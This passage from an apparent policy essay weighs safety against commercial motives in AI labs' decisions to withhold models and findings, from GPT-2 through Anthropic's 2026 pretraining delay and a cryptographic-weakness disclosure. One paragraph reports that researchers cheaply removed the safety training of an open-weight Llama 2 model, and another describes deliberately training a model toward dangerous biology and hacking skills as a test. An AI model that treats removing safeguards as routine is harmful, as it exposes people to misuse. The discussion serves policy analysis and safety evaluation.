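The case does fairly well on the four tests. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), several of whom worked at OpenAI, had already suggested in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, and OpenAI gave the same reason when it withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019.

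Commercial secrecy does not explain well why OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in March 2019 and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July, which gave it more reason to guard a valuable model, yet it still released the model that year. A desire for publicity is harder to rule out. It could explain the dramatic announcement, but not as easily why OpenAI spent the next nine months on outside studies that made the model look less frightening.

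The argument therefore probably delayed the release of GPT-2, but it did not stop the research. OpenAI went on to train GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters, and described it in a paper in May 2020.

### Paid access and commercial secrecy

OpenAI never published the GPT-3 model. In June 2020 it announced an interface that let approved customers send text to the model and receive its output. OpenAI said it chose this approach because sales would pay for its research, most people could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and it could cut off customers who misused it.

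Brundage and colleagues had already listed access through a central provider among their suggestions in 2018, so the safety reason was not an afterthought. But the commercial reason would probably have been sufficient, because a company that sells access to a model has a motive not to give the model away.

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI also withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He had a clear incentive to call safety the main reason, so his answer is strong evidence that the secrecy was mainly commercial.

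Meta is a useful comparison because it earns its money from advertising. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing them openly did not undermine its revenue. Companies' views on openness have tended to match their business models, as one would expect if safety arguments had little influence on either side.

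In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models only to researchers who applied, but somebody posted the files online within about a week. That July, Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2, including most businesses. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have also released powerful models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model.

Supporters say open weights let outsiders study a model and prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. Critics answer that users can remove the safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A company can't recall weights it has published, so it can't block such a user as it could if it provided access only through an interface.

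Safety and commercial secrecy are easier to separate as motives when a company departs from its usual practice. In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, which can imitate a voice from a two-second recording, but withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. Meta normally released such work and did not sell access to it, so commercial secrecy explains the decision less well, though the company might still have feared a scandal. Meta also published a paper describing how the system worked, so it withheld the finished tool but not the research.

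In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, part of its first set of open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had postponed the release for more safety tests, in which its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They concluded that even after this training, the model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. The safety argument seems to have affected when OpenAI released the model and what it tested first, though Chinese competition gave it a strong reason to release something.

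Restrictions in 2026 have often applied to particular abilities. In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to reassure governments about risk while persuading investors that their businesses were growing. OpenAI gave up some early sales to security customers but could still sell the model for other uses. The restriction was therefore a fairly cheap way to address a serious concern, and it could also have helped the company's reputation.

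### Cryptographic findings

Companies have also restricted research findings, which is more unusual. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

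They also urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They said these methods do not share the same weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Anthropic's other publications help explain why it withheld these findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks, one that weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and one that worked on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic also published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum cryptography. If it had mainly wanted to protect its methods from competitors, it would have had reason to withhold those results too.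 It withheld the findings about cryptography people already rely on, as the safety argument would recommend.

The government's involvement is a more serious rival explanation. The companies consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which interstice (2026) copied onto the forum LessWrong, compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. It reports that the Trump administration also asked the companies to pause this line of work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) feared, among other things, that China could steal the research.

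Security researchers also have a long-standing custom of reporting a flaw privately and giving people time to fix it. Given that custom and the government's involvement, the companies might have kept the details secret even if nobody had made a safety argument about AI. They still gave up the scientific credit for full publication, although announcing an important secret discovery brings some prestige too. Outsiders can't check how promptly the companies reported the weaknesses, because the dates are secret.

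The joint statement contains no promise to pause. The companies defend testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, because early discovery gives defenders time to respond. They cite Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, which separates caution about disclosure from slowing discovery itself. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports the first and opposes the second. Her case runs roughly as follows:

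1. People have good reason to trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it.
2. Such attempts depend on open research and independent review.
3. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.
4. Slowing legitimate research would therefore leave defenders less prepared without stopping their adversaries.

Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on her own authority. The cryptographer Matthew Green had made a related point in July, quoted in Willison (2026). He thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, because the world is already replacing its older cryptography.

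The fear of theft is the best answer to the third and fourth steps. An adversary can steal even unpublished research, and doing so could save years over making the same discovery alone, which it might eventually do. How much this matters depends on how well the companies guard their findings and how close other countries already are, and neither is public. A pause also makes more sense if it lasts only until people have replaced the vulnerable systems.

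The companies did accept one limit that could affect research. They are adding safeguards to their internal models as well as their commercial ones, to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Depending on how strict they are, these safeguards may make some experiments harder for the companies' own staff.

### Anthropic's delay and release pause

On 30 November, five days before the joint statement, Anthropic went beyond withholding finished work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws to slow the development of the most powerful models and described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Amodei had co-written the GPT-2 paper at OpenAI, so he had already seen one of his models held back.

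Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights against theft, and he said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

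Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough. It had limited its employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

Anthropic's training delay was closer to a decision not to do research than holding back GPT-2 was, but it stopped only one large training run. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reproduces a TechCrunch report that smaller experiments continued. Amodei expected them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

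The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is compatible with Amodei's claim because he was describing the setback to Anthropic's own schedule, and a company can lose weeks to its competitors while dangerous capabilities arrive at nearly the same time.

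It is hard to judge how much Anthropic sacrificed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors don't seem to have regarded the delay as a serious loss, but one day's share price is poor evidence of what it cost, because they may have been reacting to other news or may have valued the better security. Anthropic had also recently raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, so it could afford to wait (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

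Moving staff is a clearer sacrifice. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Nolan reports that it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Those people can't improve the next product in the meantime, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have got it by giving up less.

Causes other than safety arguments could explain these decisions. A commenter called Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Protecting the weights also protects a valuable commercial asset. Anthropic was under pressure from former employees and protesters. Restraint can also help it recruit, since Amodei says candidates often choose the company for its responsible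 practices. VandeHei reports that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If any of these were Anthropic's, the company may have paused the release partly to comply, as well as because of the weak classifiers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's record is mixed. In his view, the company sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice. That seems to fit the evidence. Amodei has been concerned about safety since at least 2016, and the redeployment of staff suggests that he means what he says, but nobody outside the company knows what its training schedule would otherwise have been.

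Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development. He thinks it is impossible in practice and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, resuming slowly if the talks failed. The two sides disagree largely about how long it will take to learn to align superintelligent systems. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland's group expects that to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

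Anthropic's other new step is to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. AI systems have become important research tools, so the wait directly restricts how Anthropic's researchers work. The AI Futures Project predicts that keeping up this wait as AI takes over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. It expects the training delay to have a much smaller effect. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.
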